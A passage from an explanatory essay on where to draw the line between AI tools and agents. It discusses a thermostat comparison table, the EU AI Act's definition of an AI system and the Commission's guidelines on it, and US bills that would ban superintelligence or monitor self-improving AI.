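|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The thermostat | The thermostat | The thermostat and the occupant |
| Source of action | The switch | The switch | The switch and the occupant's hand on the dial |
| Goal | A steady temperature | A steady temperature | A warm room at a bearable cost |
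| What counts as adapting | A different output | A different rule | A different rule |
| Is it an agent? | Yes | No | Yes, if the occupant turns the dial down when fuel gets expensive |

People who disagree about the thermostat can go down the table to find the row where they differ. Someone using frame A and someone using frame B agree on the facts about the device and differ only about adaptation. If two people both use frame B and give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' test also gives a definite answer once the variables are fixed. But a frame can contain vague words, such as "bearable", so fixing the frame doesn't always remove the blur.

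### Clear cases

Tools and agents really do differ, even though no sharp step separates them. Someone who denies this because there is no sharp step is repeating the heap argument. On all three responses to the paradox, the program with 1,000 approvals is a tool and the program with none is not.

A coding agent that works alone overnight is much more of an agent than a pocket calculator. It scores at least as high on all five of Bent's dimensions, so the two can be ranked however the dimensions are weighted. Definitions disagree about where to draw the line. Franklin and Graesser's definition counts the coding agent as an agent while it works on a task, and Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes both systems. But no serious definition includes the calculator and excludes the coding agent.

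### The European line

Lawmakers often have to draw a sharp line through a continuous change. People become fit to vote gradually, so a voting age of 17 might work as well as 18, but 8 or 48 would not. A legal threshold can be arbitrary by a year or two and still be reasonable.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they are agents, but it defines them using some of the same properties that define agents. Article 3(1) covers any machine-based system built to work with "varying levels of autonomy", which "may exhibit adaptiveness" once people start using it. The system has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. The definition has applied since February 2, 2025.

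The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act's definition excludes very little software, although it suggests a scale. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program that needs a person to type in every input still has enough autonomy if nobody has "explicitly and exactly specified" its output. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act uses the word "may". The definition therefore distinguishes AI systems from other software mostly by whether the system "infers". The Act's introductory text contrasts inference with software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

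The guidelines also exclude some optimisation software that does infer. Software that only speeds up or approximates an established optimisation method doesn't go beyond "basic data processing", and many years of use are a sign that it belongs in this group. One example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. Such software can adjust itself to improve its computing performance and still be excluded, as long as it doesn't adjust its "decision making models in an intelligent way".

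An ordinary compiler probably falls outside the definition, since engineers wrote its rules. A compiler that used a trained model to find fast code sooner might also fall outside, if the model only made the search more efficient. The administrator in 2012 saw thinking up new optimisations as a mark of independence, whereas the guidelines list merely speeding up optimisation as a reason to exempt software.

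The route planner is harder to classify. It has enough autonomy, because nobody specified the route. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, which suggests that the planner is one. But they exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, and a planner that uses the A* method works in much the same way. There is a stronger case for counting a planner that learns to predict traffic from data as an AI system, although the traveller sees the same kind of output.

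Critics noticed such problems early. The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on February 6, 2025, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found that the draft's examples seemed to lack "an obvious underlying logic". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out that the guidelines exclude systems for improving optimisation while accepting that an AI system's objective may be to optimise something. These two positions can be consistent, because speeding up a search is different from having something to search for. The chess example is harder to defend, and it is still in the final text of July 2025.

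The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, so the answer will matter very little for most route planners.

### American bills about self-improvement

Some members of the US Congress want to draw a line at AI that helps to build better AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The phrase about modification would cover a tool that needs only a small wrapper, but "easily" is another imprecise word. Cappelletti's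 (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only systems that exceed human ability, which is a higher threshold. The difference matters because some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, notes that the text mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

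The strongest coding agents may already meet this test. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason argues that people could debate whether METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that applying the word "automate" requires no such judgement. The heap paradox arises here too, though, because agents automate many research tasks but not the whole process, and a court would have to decide how much is enough.

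AI researchers could hardly work without compilers, so on a literal reading a compiler greatly accelerates AI research. The sponsors presumably don't mean to ban compilers. But if a compiler is exempt because it isn't an AI system, a court will need a definition of an AI system, and Europe's experience suggests that such a definition won't be easy to write.

This test also doesn't separate tools from agents. A program that only answered questions would have the banned characteristic if its answers greatly sped up AI research, while a trading program could run unattended for years without having it. That is reasonable for a bill about where AI research might lead, but it means keeping AI as a tool, as Karnofsky proposed, wouldn't be enough to comply.

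The bill isn't law. In November, Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress.

Another bill would measure self-improvement without banning it. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems develop new models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for estimates of "work completed without human review", which is much like counting approvals in the deletion program. Evaluators could record that a coding agent did a tenth of a laboratory's research unreviewed and that a backup daemon did none, without deciding whether either was an agent.

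Three broader bills would rely on a regulator's judgement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. In early December 2026 all three were still proposals, and the SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft. A regulator can examine a borderline system in detail and revise its tests as AI changes, which is harder to do with a list written into a statute. However, developers can't tell from the law alone which models they may release.
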